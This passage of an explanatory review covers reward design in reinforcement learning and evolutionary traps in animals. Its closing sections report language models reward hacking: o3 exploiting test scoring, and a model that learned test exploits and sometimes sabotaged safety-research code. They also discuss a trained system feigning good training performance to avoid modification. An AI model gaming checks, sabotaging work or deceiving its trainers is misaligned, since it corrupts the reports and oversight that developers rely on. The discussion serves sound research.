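Without reward networks, the groups ended up earning nothing in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, which is what they get by picking apples as fast as they can. When each agent had its own reward network, scored by that agent's earnings, Cleanup did not improve and Harvest improved only moderately. When all five players shared one network, scored by the group's total earnings, they did as well as agents with a hand-designed dislike of inequality. That comparison changes both whether the network is shared and how it is scored. Individual networks also did very well if cooperative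 agents played only with one another, so cooperation does not require a group score.

The shared networks had to work with whichever policies they were paired with, which is some evidence that they suited more than one learner. They seem less likely to transfer to another game. In Cleanup, rewarding agents for other players' earnings was enough, whereas the networks evolved for Harvest combined two large terms with opposite signs.

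### Rewards that evolve without a score

Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, dispensed with an explicit score. Simulated creatures live among plants, eat, breed and die, and their reward is a weighted sum:

reward = θ₁ × food eaten + θ₂ × offspring + θ₃ × pain + θ₄ × coins collected + …

The remaining terms concern other things the creatures can exchange. Each creature inherits its mother's weights, along with an expected total for each kind of reward by a given age. When it becomes a mother, it compares its own totals with the expected ones. If it has gained more than expected from coins, its offspring inherit a slightly higher weight on coins and a higher expectation. If it has gained less, both go down. Creatures that starve leave no offspring, so their adjustments disappear. Only the weight on pain is fixed. All the creatures share one policy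 that never stops learning, so each creature's inherited changes influence what the whole population learns to do.

Coins are useless in this world, but Bailey at first gave them the same weight as food, 0.3. The supply then rose from 10 coins every ten seconds to either 107 or 150 after 10,000 seconds, and kept rising. Creatures that went on collecting coins had too little time to eat and breed. The table shows how many populations survived:

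| What could change | Slower rise | Faster rise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Policy and rewards | 8 of 10 | 10 of 12 |
| Policy, rewards and inherited bodily traits | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

Populations that learned with fixed rewards lasted about 50% longer but still died out. In the third row, the weight on coins fell to 0.03 or 0.04 in the surviving populations. When coins instead supplied energy and made breeding more likely, their weight rose to the maximum of 1, even in populations that had never encountered a coin and began with a weight of 0.001. When coins were a strong poison and the supply rose quickly, all 12 populations died out before their rewards could adapt.

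The method therefore works in some new conditions, if the population survives long enough and the reward already has a term for the new object. Bailey judged success by survival rather than by the amount of reward. This matters because creatures could have raised their total reward simply by inheriting larger weights, although Bailey found no steady rise of that kind in unchanging conditions.

### Tracing the payoff back through the learner

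Evolution finds out whether a change helps by trying it. If the learner's update is a smooth formula, a designer can instead calculate which small change to the reward would raise the payoff. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, did this with two neural networks, a policy with parameters θ and an internal reward with parameters η. The inner update improves the policy:

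θ′ = θ + α × (slope of [payoff + λ × internal reward] with respect to θ)

The outer update improves the reward:

η′ = η + β × (slope of payoff with respect to θ′) × (slope of θ′ with respect to η)

Here α and β are step sizes, and λ is the weight on the internal reward. Suppose η is a bonus for opening boxes. Raising η by 1 would increase the agent's tendency to open boxes by 0.1 at the next update, and each unit of that tendency adds 3 meals. Raising η by 1 would therefore add 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 meals, so the outer update raises η. If opening boxes reduced the number of meals the agent gets, the product would be negative and the outer update would lower η.

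The learner makes each action more likely in proportion to the return that followed it, so the reward network affects the policy through that return. For an action at time t, the second slope is

αλ × (sₜ + γsₜ₊₁ + γ²sₜ₊₂ + …) × (slope of the log probability of the action with respect to θ)

where s is the amount by which the internal reward at each step changes with η. To measure the payoff of the updated policy, the agent would normally have to act again. Zheng and colleagues instead reuse the same experience and weight each action by its new probability divided by its old one. The search thus costs an extra network and some calculation, but no extra lives.

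The experiments measured payoff separately, as the score in 15 Atari video games. Agents with a learned reward beat ordinary agents in all 15, by more than 10% in nine. The comparison somewhat favors the method, because the learned-reward agents had two extra settings and the reported results use the best values found, while the ordinary agents kept their defaults. On five simulated robots that received their payoff only every 20 steps, the method helped four and harmed the fifth, a four-legged robot called Ant. Each reward developed along with one agent in one task, so the experiments don't show whether it would work for other agents or tasks.

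The outer update accounts for a reward's effect through only one policy change. In the version of the Boxes world where food appears halfway through life, opening an empty box brings no return at the next update, so this method would have no basis for rewarding it. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) instead evaluated rewards by the return over an agent's whole life. Tracing a reward's influence through thousands of updates would take too much computation, so they traced it through a limited number and trained another network to estimate the return from the rest of the life.

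In one grid, a hidden goal stayed in the same place throughout the agent's lifetime of 200 attempts. The learned reward favoured unvisited places until the agent found the goal, then stopped encouraging exploration, whereas a bonus based on visit counts continued to encourage it. In another grid, the agent had to fetch a key, which earned no task reward, before it could open a box. Agents that learned from the task reward alone never learned to open one, but agents with the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration. When two objects exchanged values every 250 attempts, the learned reward began to penalise the object the agent preferred shortly before each exchange, so the agent switched sooner.

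This work has the clearest evidence that a learned reward can carry over to new learners. The researchers gave finished rewards to agents with reversed controls, agents with four additional diagonal moves, and agents that used Q-learning, a different method from the one used when the rewards were developed. All of them learned usefully. The reward depended on changes in the agent's situation, not on which action caused them. Passing on a ready-made policy instead worked better when the controls stayed the same but poorly when they were reversed.

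The new agents still faced tasks from the same small family of grid worlds, so the result is weaker evidence about new environments. The reward network also retained information from earlier attempts, which the policies could not do. It therefore supplied memory as well as motivation, as did the recency reward that sent the bird along different corridors.

### Correcting a designer's hints

Designers often have a rough idea of what an agent should do on the way to its goal. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) combines the payoff, a hint based on that idea and a learned term into one reward, with weights that depend on the situation. An inner search trains a policy on this reward, while an outer search adjusts the weights to raise the payoff alone.

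They avoid storing every step of the learner's history by considering where learning ends. A policy that has settled has an update Δ of zero. If a reward weight φ changes slightly, θ must shift so that Δ stays at zero, which gives

slope of θ with respect to φ = −(slope of Δ with respect to φ) / (slope of Δ with respect to θ)

For example, if Δ = φ − 2θ, learning ends at θ = φ/2, and the formula gives −1/(−2) = 1/2, which is the derivative of φ/2 with respect to φ. With many parameters, the division becomes a matrix inverse, which the researchers approximate. The memory needed does not grow with the number of inner updates.

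They tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart and on driving a weak car out of a valley. The hints rewarded the agent for copying a policy or, in the last column, for high speed. The figures are average payoffs:

| How the hint enters the reward | Pole, good hint | Pole, bad hint | Car, good hint | Car, partly useful hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simply added | 498.9 | 9.0 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
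| As a potential | 9.0 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| With learned weights | 487.2 | 475.5 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The learned weights slightly reduced performance when the hint was good and prevented very poor performance when it was bad. Potentials gave strange results because these hints for the pole depended on the agent's action, and the guarantee for potential-based shaping doesn't cover such hints. Suppose the potential is 1 whenever the agent copies the chosen policy, and the discount factor is 0.99. Each further step of copying then earns 0.99 − 1 = −0.01. This penalty for copying hurts the agent when the policy is good and helps it when the policy is bad.

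Judging a reward by the behaviour it produces at the end of learning can mislead when agents have short lives. The agent that could learn to fish, for instance, did better with a reward that kept it eating worms when it had only 20,000 steps to live. Gupta and colleagues encourage quick learning differently, by favouring rewards that still produce a good policy when the learner discounts the future heavily. They also tested each reward in the task where it was learned, so their results apply to bad hints rather than new environments.

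### Following the learner's progress

A reward that helps an agent early in training can be useless later. Suppose an agent must pick up a key before going to a goal. A bonus for picking up the key can help the agent learn at first, but not once it always does so. A bonus for approaching the goal with the key has no effect until the agent starts picking up the key.

In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) has a teacher choose new rewards as the learner changes. The teacher estimates how informative different rewards would be for the learner's current policy, then supplies the most informative one that is simple enough for a person to interpret. The learner trains on that reward for a while before the teacher chooses again. Devidze tested this method in a room with a goal and on a line with a key, using single learners and groups that began with different policies,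 and measured performance separately with the original reward. Each learner gets its own sequence of rewards, so only the procedure carries over to a new learner.

The teacher must already know the best policy and its values, so the method cannot be used on problems nobody can yet solve. It makes most sense where the teacher can influence the learner only through rewards. Devidze also describes a version without a teacher, in which the agent learns its own internal rewards and adds exploration bonuses. This version requires less knowledge at the start, but the agent has to learn from experience what the teacher would have known.

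### Rewards written by language models

Since a reward function is a short piece of code, a language model can write one. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes Eureka, the best-known system of this kind. A language model reads the code of a simulated environment and a description of the task, then writes candidate rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a policy on them, and the language model uses a summary of the training to write improved versions. Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. Text2Reward, which also uses comments from people, matched or beat expert rewards on most of 17 tasks.

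*RF-Agent* (2026) gives the language model more detailed feedback, including how each component of a reward changed during training, success rates and the length of attempts. It then prompts the model to combine the best components of several rewards. It compares rewards using a separate task score, so a reward does not rank higher just because its values are larger.

A language model starts from plausible ideas, which should reduce the number of bad candidates, but testing each candidate still requires training an agent. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026), which searches for learning rules rather than rewards, reports that full training in several environments, repeated with different random seeds, limits how far it can search. The new rules it found were also recombinations of existing mechanisms. *EvoNav* (2026), a system for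 robot navigation, searches in three stages and guides the first with correlation scores, which presumably take less computation than training an agent each time.

Most such searches produce a trained policy for one task. Beating an expert's reward on that task does not show that the reward would suit a different robot or building. *GRACE* (2025) comes closer to testing generality. One experiment searched for a single reward that would cover many tasks in a simulated world, with each task's goal given in words. It found a high-scoring reward in fewer than 100 rounds, using demonstrations of good behaviour instead of a stated payoff. Agents sometimes failed to learn from rewards that fit the demonstrations because the feedback gave them too little guidance, so GRACE used the language model to add shaping terms.

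### Confidence as a reward

Language models often learn mathematics from a reward for matching a known answer. Such answers are not always available, so researchers have tried rewarding models for confidence instead. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses the model's certainty about its own output as the only reward. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewards low entropy, whereas many exploration rewards favour variety. Both papers report improved reasoning.

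This could work without any new information. Suppose that on seven questions in ten, a model gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other three, it gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 54%. If training rewards the most common answer to each question until the model always gives it, accuracy rises to 70%, but the model is now always wrong on those three questions.

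Later evidence is less encouraging. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared five rewards of this type on one small language model and concluded that they eventually lead to collapse, however carefully one tunes the settings. The decline was slowest when the reward was agreement among answers or the model's self-certainty. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens (words or parts of words) in an answer made answers too short. Ten tokens at 90% each give a product of 35%, while fifty at 95% each give less than 8%, so the shorter answer gets a higher reward even though the model is less certain of each token. Averaging over the answer instead encouraged the model to pad it with repetition.

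*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) reproduced the collapse in other neural networks. In a plain network, collapse became more likely with more training problems and with higher initial uncertainty. Accuracy could fall to chance while the network remained confident. Plain networks did not always collapse; in the most confident one, the reward rose and accuracy on unseen problems stayed far above chance. *Two is better than one* (2026) also reports that single confidence signals collapse under long training, but that combining confidence with agreement among answers keeps training stable. Both signals still come from the model, which can give the same wrong answer repeatedly and with confidence.

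### The payoff still has to be stated

Training with confidence rewards doesn't require correct answers, but researchers needed them to discover that the models had got worse. The other methods depend more directly on a payoff measure. In one of Gupta and colleagues' grids, an agent could receive a reward of 100 for reaching a goal and 50 for entering the central square. An agent that added the two rewards tended to circle around the centre. The outer search learned to penalise entering the central square only because the researchers had designated the 100 as the payoff and the 50 as a hint, and it would have preserved the circling if they had reversed those labels.

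A designer who uses an outer search must therefore still specify what the agent is for, though this is easier in some respects than writing an internal reward. An internal reward has to give frequent, useful feedback about things the agent can sense. A payoff measure only has to rank agents' completed lifetimes, so it can use a slow test, an expensive instrument or a person's judgment. For example, it is easier to tell whether a bicycle reached its destination than to reward every movement of the handlebars correctly. But the measure must also rank lifetimes that the designer never imagined, and a longer search is more likely to produce an agent that exploits a flaw in the measure.

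*GRACE* uses demonstrations instead of a stated goal. Several rewards can usually explain the same demonstrations, and they may disagree in situations the demonstrations leave out. Bailey gives this as a reason to rely on survival instead, which suits a model of living things whose goals nobody can write down. It suits a sample-gathering robot only if someone arranges to replace robots that gather few samples, and that arrangement is itself a payoff measure.

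Wang and colleagues scored shared rewards in the apple games by the group's total earnings, which do not depend on who gets the apples. Groups in Cleanup divided their earnings less equally than groups in Harvest, even when the total was high. If one agent cleans while four others eat, the score is the same as if all five had taken turns and collected as many apples. A designer who cares how earnings are divided has to include that in the score.

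## When internal reward and payoff separate

An internal reward is useful only as long as what it rewards tends to come with the payoff. A taste for sweetness helped our ancestors because almost everything sweet they could find contained energy. A diet drink tastes just as sweet but supplies almost no energy, and people like it anyway. Their senses and ability to learn are working normally, and the reward is the same as before, but the food supply has changed.

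### Responding to a few features

Animals are easiest to mislead when they respond to only one or two features of a thing. *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study* (Tinbergen, 1948) reviewed experiments in which innate responses depended on a few features, which it called sign stimuli. In spring, a male three-spined stickleback has a red belly and defends a territory. When experimenters put model fish into more than 20 territories, the owners attacked models with red undersides much more fiercely than silvery ones. Shape hardly mattered, since crude red models provoked attacks and realistic ones without red had little effect. A male that had grown up alone reacted the same way. In David Lack's tests, robins attacked a tuft of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast.

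Such a rule works well as long as the animal meets only the things its ancestors met, but this doesn't determine how the animal will respond to anything else. Suppose a goose's eggs are 80 to 90 mm long. A goose that prefers the largest round object and a goose that prefers objects close to 90 mm will treat real eggs alike, so selection cannot favour either rule over the other. But the first goose would prefer a 220 mm football to an egg, and the second would prefer the egg. A Macmillan biology textbook reports that many birds respond most strongly to the largest round object available, and that a football triggers a goose's retrieval behaviour even more strongly than an egg does. It attributes this to selection, which probably favoured responding to large eggs but never acted on responses to eggs the size of a football.

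Ethologists call the football a supernormal stimulus, one that draws a stronger response than the natural object. The best-known case concerns gull chicks, which peck at the red spot on a parent's bill to make the parent bring up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and Perdeck reported that chicks pecked faster at a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end than at a parent's bill. They suggested that the rod resembled the bill as a crouching hatchling first sees it.

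Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested that explanation and found little support for it. Chicks also chose food that was red, thin or striped, which is some evidence that the rod appeals to innate food preferences. But she couldn't rule out that the response is a useless by-product of how the chick's nervous system works. The chicks changed their pecking quickly with experience, so a newly hatched chick's preference for the rod may not last if the rod never produces food.

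These experiments measured how strongly an object triggers a response, not how rewarding the animal finds it. They are good evidence that selection can leave a preference without an upper limit, but weaker evidence about internal reward.

### Traps in a changed habitat

People also mislead animals unintentionally by changing their habitats. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) uses the term evolutionary trap for any case in which a cue that once led animals to good decisions no longer does. An ecological trap is an evolutionary trap that affects where animals choose to live. A trapped population can die out if it shrinks too far before it adapts.

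In an article on the review *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013), National Geographic (2013) describes a Cuban tree frog trying to eat a Christmas light. Selection shaped the frog's attack, but Christmas lights are too recent for selection to have changed it.

Traps differ in severity. *Plastic ingestion as an evolutionary trap* (Santos, Machovsky-Capuska and Andrades, 2021) describes a mild form, in which the animal cannot tell a poor option from a good one. In the severe form, the animal prefers the poor option. Robertson and Blumstein (2019) explain that this can happen when the option with the lowest fitness carries the cues that used to go with the highest.

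To show that an animal is in a trap, a researcher needs evidence about both its preferences and its fitness. An animal that does badly in a poor habitat may have had nowhere else to go. Robertson warned in *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence* that much of the literature cited as evidence for ecological traps may be weak because researchers lacked a clear account of what a trap is.

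### Why turtles eat plastic

Santos and colleagues counted at least 1,565 species recorded eating plastic, 1,288 of them marine. They explain this behavior with the same signal-detection theory that Getty and Krebs applied to great tits hunting camouflaged prey. An animal accepts an item if it looks or smells enough like food, and the threshold depends on how much the animal loses by eating something that isn't food and by rejecting something that is.

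Suppose a turtle cannot distinguish certain pieces of plastic from food. Each food item gives it 1 unit of benefit, and each piece of plastic does 5 units of harm. Eating all the items it cannot tell apart is worthwhile as long as less than one in six is plastic. If the turtle is starving and food is worth 3 units, the limit rises to three in eight. The turtle's ancestors met no plastic, so selection could have favoured accepting every such item. The rule becomes harmful only when the share of plastic exceeds the limit, even though the turtle has not changed.

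Santos and colleagues therefore expect animals to eat more plastic when it is common, when it resembles their prey, and when the animals are hungry or have broad diets. The evidence is consistent with this, but they found only 43 studies with a suitable design.

Pfaller, Goforth and colleagues (2020), in *Odors from marine plastic debris elicit foraging behavior in sea turtles*, tested how 15 captive-reared loggerheads, about five months old, responded to smells. They piped four odours into the air above each turtle's tank in random order: deionised water, turtle food, a clean plastic bottle, and a bottle that had spent five weeks in the sea and grown a coating of living organisms. The turtles held their nostrils above the surface to sample the air more than three times as long for food and the fouled plastic as for water and the clean plastic. Their responses to food and fouled plastic did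 not differ significantly.

The comparison with the clean bottle makes this result persuasive, because it shows that the turtles were responding to what grows on plastic and not to plastic itself. They may have smelled dimethyl sulfide, a gas from algae and microbes. According to *Exploiting common senses*, plastic that has spent a long time at sea and the prey of many seabirds both give off this gas. But Pfaller and colleagues could not say which chemicals the turtles detected, and they tested only the turtles' response to airborne smells, without offering them anything to eat.

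Appearance may matter as well. In *Mistaken identity?*, Schuyler, Wilcox and colleagues (2014) used a model of turtle vision to compare debris from beaches with debris from inside dead turtles. The turtles had preferred the more flexible and translucent pieces, which suggests that they are selective about what they swallow. Pfaller and colleagues object that turtles also eat plastic that looks nothing like a jellyfish. Smell could draw a turtle to an area, where it then selects pieces by sight.

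The cost of these mistakes is clearer. Murphy, Baechler and colleagues (2025), in *A quantitative risk assessment framework for mortality due to macroplastic ingestion*, analysed records of more than 10,000 post-mortem examinations:

| | Had eaten plastic | Died from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sea turtles | 47% | 4.4% |
| Seabirds | 35% | 1.6% |
| Marine mammals | 12% | 0.7% |

About one in eleven of the turtles that had eaten plastic therefore died from it. The figures come from animals found dead or stranded, so the shares may differ among living ones. The study also counted only pieces larger than 5 mm. For that reason, Carmen Morales, a marine researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A study of 10,000 marine animal necropsies reveals that one-third of birds* (2025), thinks it probably underestimates the risk.

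Plastic is thus a well-supported case of an old food cue leading animals to eat something harmful. It is unclear whether the trap is mild or severe. In most laboratory studies, animals did not prefer plastic to food, though some animals chose it over food.

Turtles may not learn to avoid eating plastic. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* notes that animals often respond to new situations in ways that worked in the past. A gull chick that pecks a rod finds out within seconds that it brings no food, but a turtle that eats plastic develops a blocked gut long after the meal, and the first blockage may kill it.

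### Three failures in artificial agents

An artificial agent can also collect plenty of reward while its payoff falls, and three mistakes can cause this. The designer may measure the payoff wrongly, so that the agent exploits the error. The agent may learn a goal that matches the reward only in training. Or the designer may improve the agent but keep a reward that suited it when it was weaker.

Suppose a designer wants a robot to gather useful samples but measures its success by the weight in its hopper. A robot that shovels in gravel will score higher than one that selects samples. Flaws like this can go unnoticed when the designer tries only a few policies. If one policy in 1,000 exploits the weight measure, a search of ten policies has a 1% chance of finding one that does, while a search of 5,000 has a 99% chance. A reward that stops once a need is met, like the homeostatic reward for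 food, would limit how much gravel the robot collects, but the robot would still be rewarded for collecting it.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to reach a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end, still jumping over obstacles skilfully. Throughout training, "get the coin" and "go right" had produced the same behaviour.

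A reward can also become outdated, even if the designer measured the payoff correctly and found the best reward for the original agent. A stronger agent can collect that reward in ways that the weaker one could not manage. Which numbers are low helps the designer find the cause:

| Failure | Designer's measured score | Internal reward | Real payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited measure | High | Usually high | Low |
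| Mislearned goal | Low in new situations | Low in new situations | Low in new situations |
| Outdated reward | Lower than it could be | High | Lower than it could be |

A better measure would stop the robot from collecting gravel, but it would not help the CoinRun agent, which needs training levels with the coin in different places. An agent whose reward is outdated needs a new search for one that suits its present abilities.

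### A better planner in the corridors

The bird that could not see the worm shows how an outdated reward might work. Its best reward gave 0.147 for a meal plus 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action from the same square. The results below are calculated from those published weights, not measured in an experiment.

With this reward the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, while one that remembered which corridor ends it had checked ate 0.1153. If a better planner with the same reward achieved this higher rate, its extra reward from eating would be

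0.147 × (0.1153 − 0.0745) = 0.006 per step

If it instead lengthened the gap between repeated actions from 10 steps to 11, its extra reward would be

0.989 × (1/10 − 1/11) = 0.009 per step

A planner that had to choose between these improvements would therefore give up worms for novelty.

Comparing two complete plans gives the same answer. The most efficient hunter uses only 19 combinations of square and action: 16 moves and three bites at the corridor ends. Over a long run, its average gap between repeats is 19 steps, and any unevenness in the gaps lowers its reward. A novelty seeker could take all five actions in all nine squares on a fixed tour of 45 steps, bumping into walls and trying to eat where there is no worm, so every gap would be 45 steps. The tour visits each corridor end once. After a meal, the next worm is equally likely to be at either of the next two ends the bird visits,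 so it finds two worms per tour on average.

| Plan | Worms per step | Reward from eating | Reward from novelty | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most efficient hunting | 0.115 | 0.017 | At most 0.937 | At most 0.954 |
| Tour of every action in every square | 0.044 | 0.007 | 0.967 | 0.974 |

A planner that accurately predicted this reward would rank the tour above efficient hunting. It would then eat fewer worms than the weaker bird the researchers chose the reward for. Another plan may score higher still, but efficient hunting cannot be the best plan under these weights. For hunting to outscore this tour, the designer would have to raise the weight on eating above 0.42, nearly three times its original value.

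Sorg and colleagues avoided the problem in their experiment on planning depth by searching for a new reward at each depth. Because each search takes a lot of computation, a designer may instead reuse the reward found for one agent in a better agent. Testing the reward with the original agent would not reveal the problem, because that agent cannot carry out the plan that the better one would choose.

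### Reward exploitation in language models

Language models have provided many recent examples of exploited measures, because developers often train them on programming and mathematics tasks that are scored automatically. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, described several in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), in which models raised their scores by interfering with or exploiting the scoring process instead of doing the task. OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30% of its runs on one set of AI-research tasks, but in fewer than 1% on a larger set of mostly software tasks. When METR asked o3 about such behaviour, it replied that this was not what users wanted.

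METR suggested that the rates differed because the model could see how the research tasks were scored. If so, the rate depends partly on opportunity, and neither percentage measures a fixed tendency. The tests also took place after training, when the model was no longer learning from its scores. They show that the model had acquired a habit or goal that led it to exploit scoring, but not which training rewards had produced that habit or goal.

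The 2026 work on confidence rewards shows the connection with training more directly. Models learned to give answers that were too short or padded, depending on which earned more reward.

Learning to exploit one measure may also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to exploit programming tests, then trained it on tasks where it could use them. As the model learned to exploit the tests, it also behaved worse on unrelated evaluations. For instance, it sometimes tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. When the training instructions said that exploiting the tests was acceptable, the model still exploited them, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared.

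This is stronger evidence about cause than METR's observations, because the researchers changed the training conditions and compared the results. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem arises on its own, because they supplied the documents and chose tasks that the model could exploit.

### The argument from evolution

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses human evolution to argue that mislearned goals could be a general problem. Natural selection is a search that scores organisms by fitness, yet it produced humans, who make plans to get other things. The usual example is contraception, which people use deliberately even when it reduces the number of their descendants. Training is also a search, and it scores neural networks by their performance on training tasks. It might produce a network that makes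 plans for a goal of its own, and pursuing that goal would have to earn a good score only in the situations that training covers.

They add that a search may favour goals that are simple to represent and quick to check, much as selection favours hunger over a desire for grandchildren. In their most worrying case, a system with a different goal performs well in training because it foresees that its designers would otherwise change it. Human evolution shows that a search can produce planners whose goals differ from the standard used to select them, but a single example cannot show how often training would do so.

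Quintin Pope objected in *Evolution Provides No Evidence for the Sharp Left Turn* (2023) that selection and training act on different things. Selection acts on genomes, which influence an animal's rewards and how it learns, but the animal learns most of its behaviour during its life. Training directly adjusts the connections that produce a network's behaviour. On this view, training an AI is more like a person's learning than like human evolution. Someone who eats ice cream and finds it rewarding comes to like it because their internal reward reinforced eating it. A designer who doesn't want an AI to value something should therefore avoid rewarding the AI for it.

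The objection is right about the difference, and it weakens any estimate that relies on evolution alone. But adjusting behaviour directly does not determine which goal produces it. Langosco and colleagues' agents were trained by adjusting their networks directly, and they still went right instead of to the coin, because training had never penalised them for this. The agents were small and played one simple game, so the result shows that the mechanism exists but not how common it is in larger systems.

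Pope's objection is also weaker when designers search for an internal reward, as in the experiments with simulated birds. An outer search sets the reward and an inner learner acquires the behaviour, just as evolution sets an animal's rewards and the animal learns how to act. Sexual desire then resembles the outdated reward in the corridors. It led to children when our ancestors had no reliable way to separate the two, but their more capable descendants developed contraception.

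In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner questioned the assumption that an agent trained with reward will come to want reward. In many learning methods, reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to the rewarded action. A robot rewarded for delivering samples might come to want samples or a full hopper, or might only acquire a habit of digging. It may have no concept of reward, so a designer cannot assume that it will try to take control of the reward signal.

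This argument applies less well to an agent that plans with an explicit model of its reward. The bird in the corridors calculates which actions will bring the most reward, so it does pursue reward. For other agents, Turner's point is compatible with Hubinger and colleagues' concern, because an agent that does not pursue its reward may pursue something worse or something better. They disagree mainly about how well designers can influence which it learns to pursue.

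Anthropic's experiment fits Turner's account, because models that exploited the same tests learned different behaviour in other situations depending on their instructions. METR's observations are harder to classify. A model might exploit a flaw in the scoring because its goal is a high score, or because training has strengthened a habit of exploiting flaws. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by leaving a familiar flaw in place and making it clear to the model that exploiting it no longer raises the score. A model whose goal is a high score should then stop, while one with a strong habit might continue.
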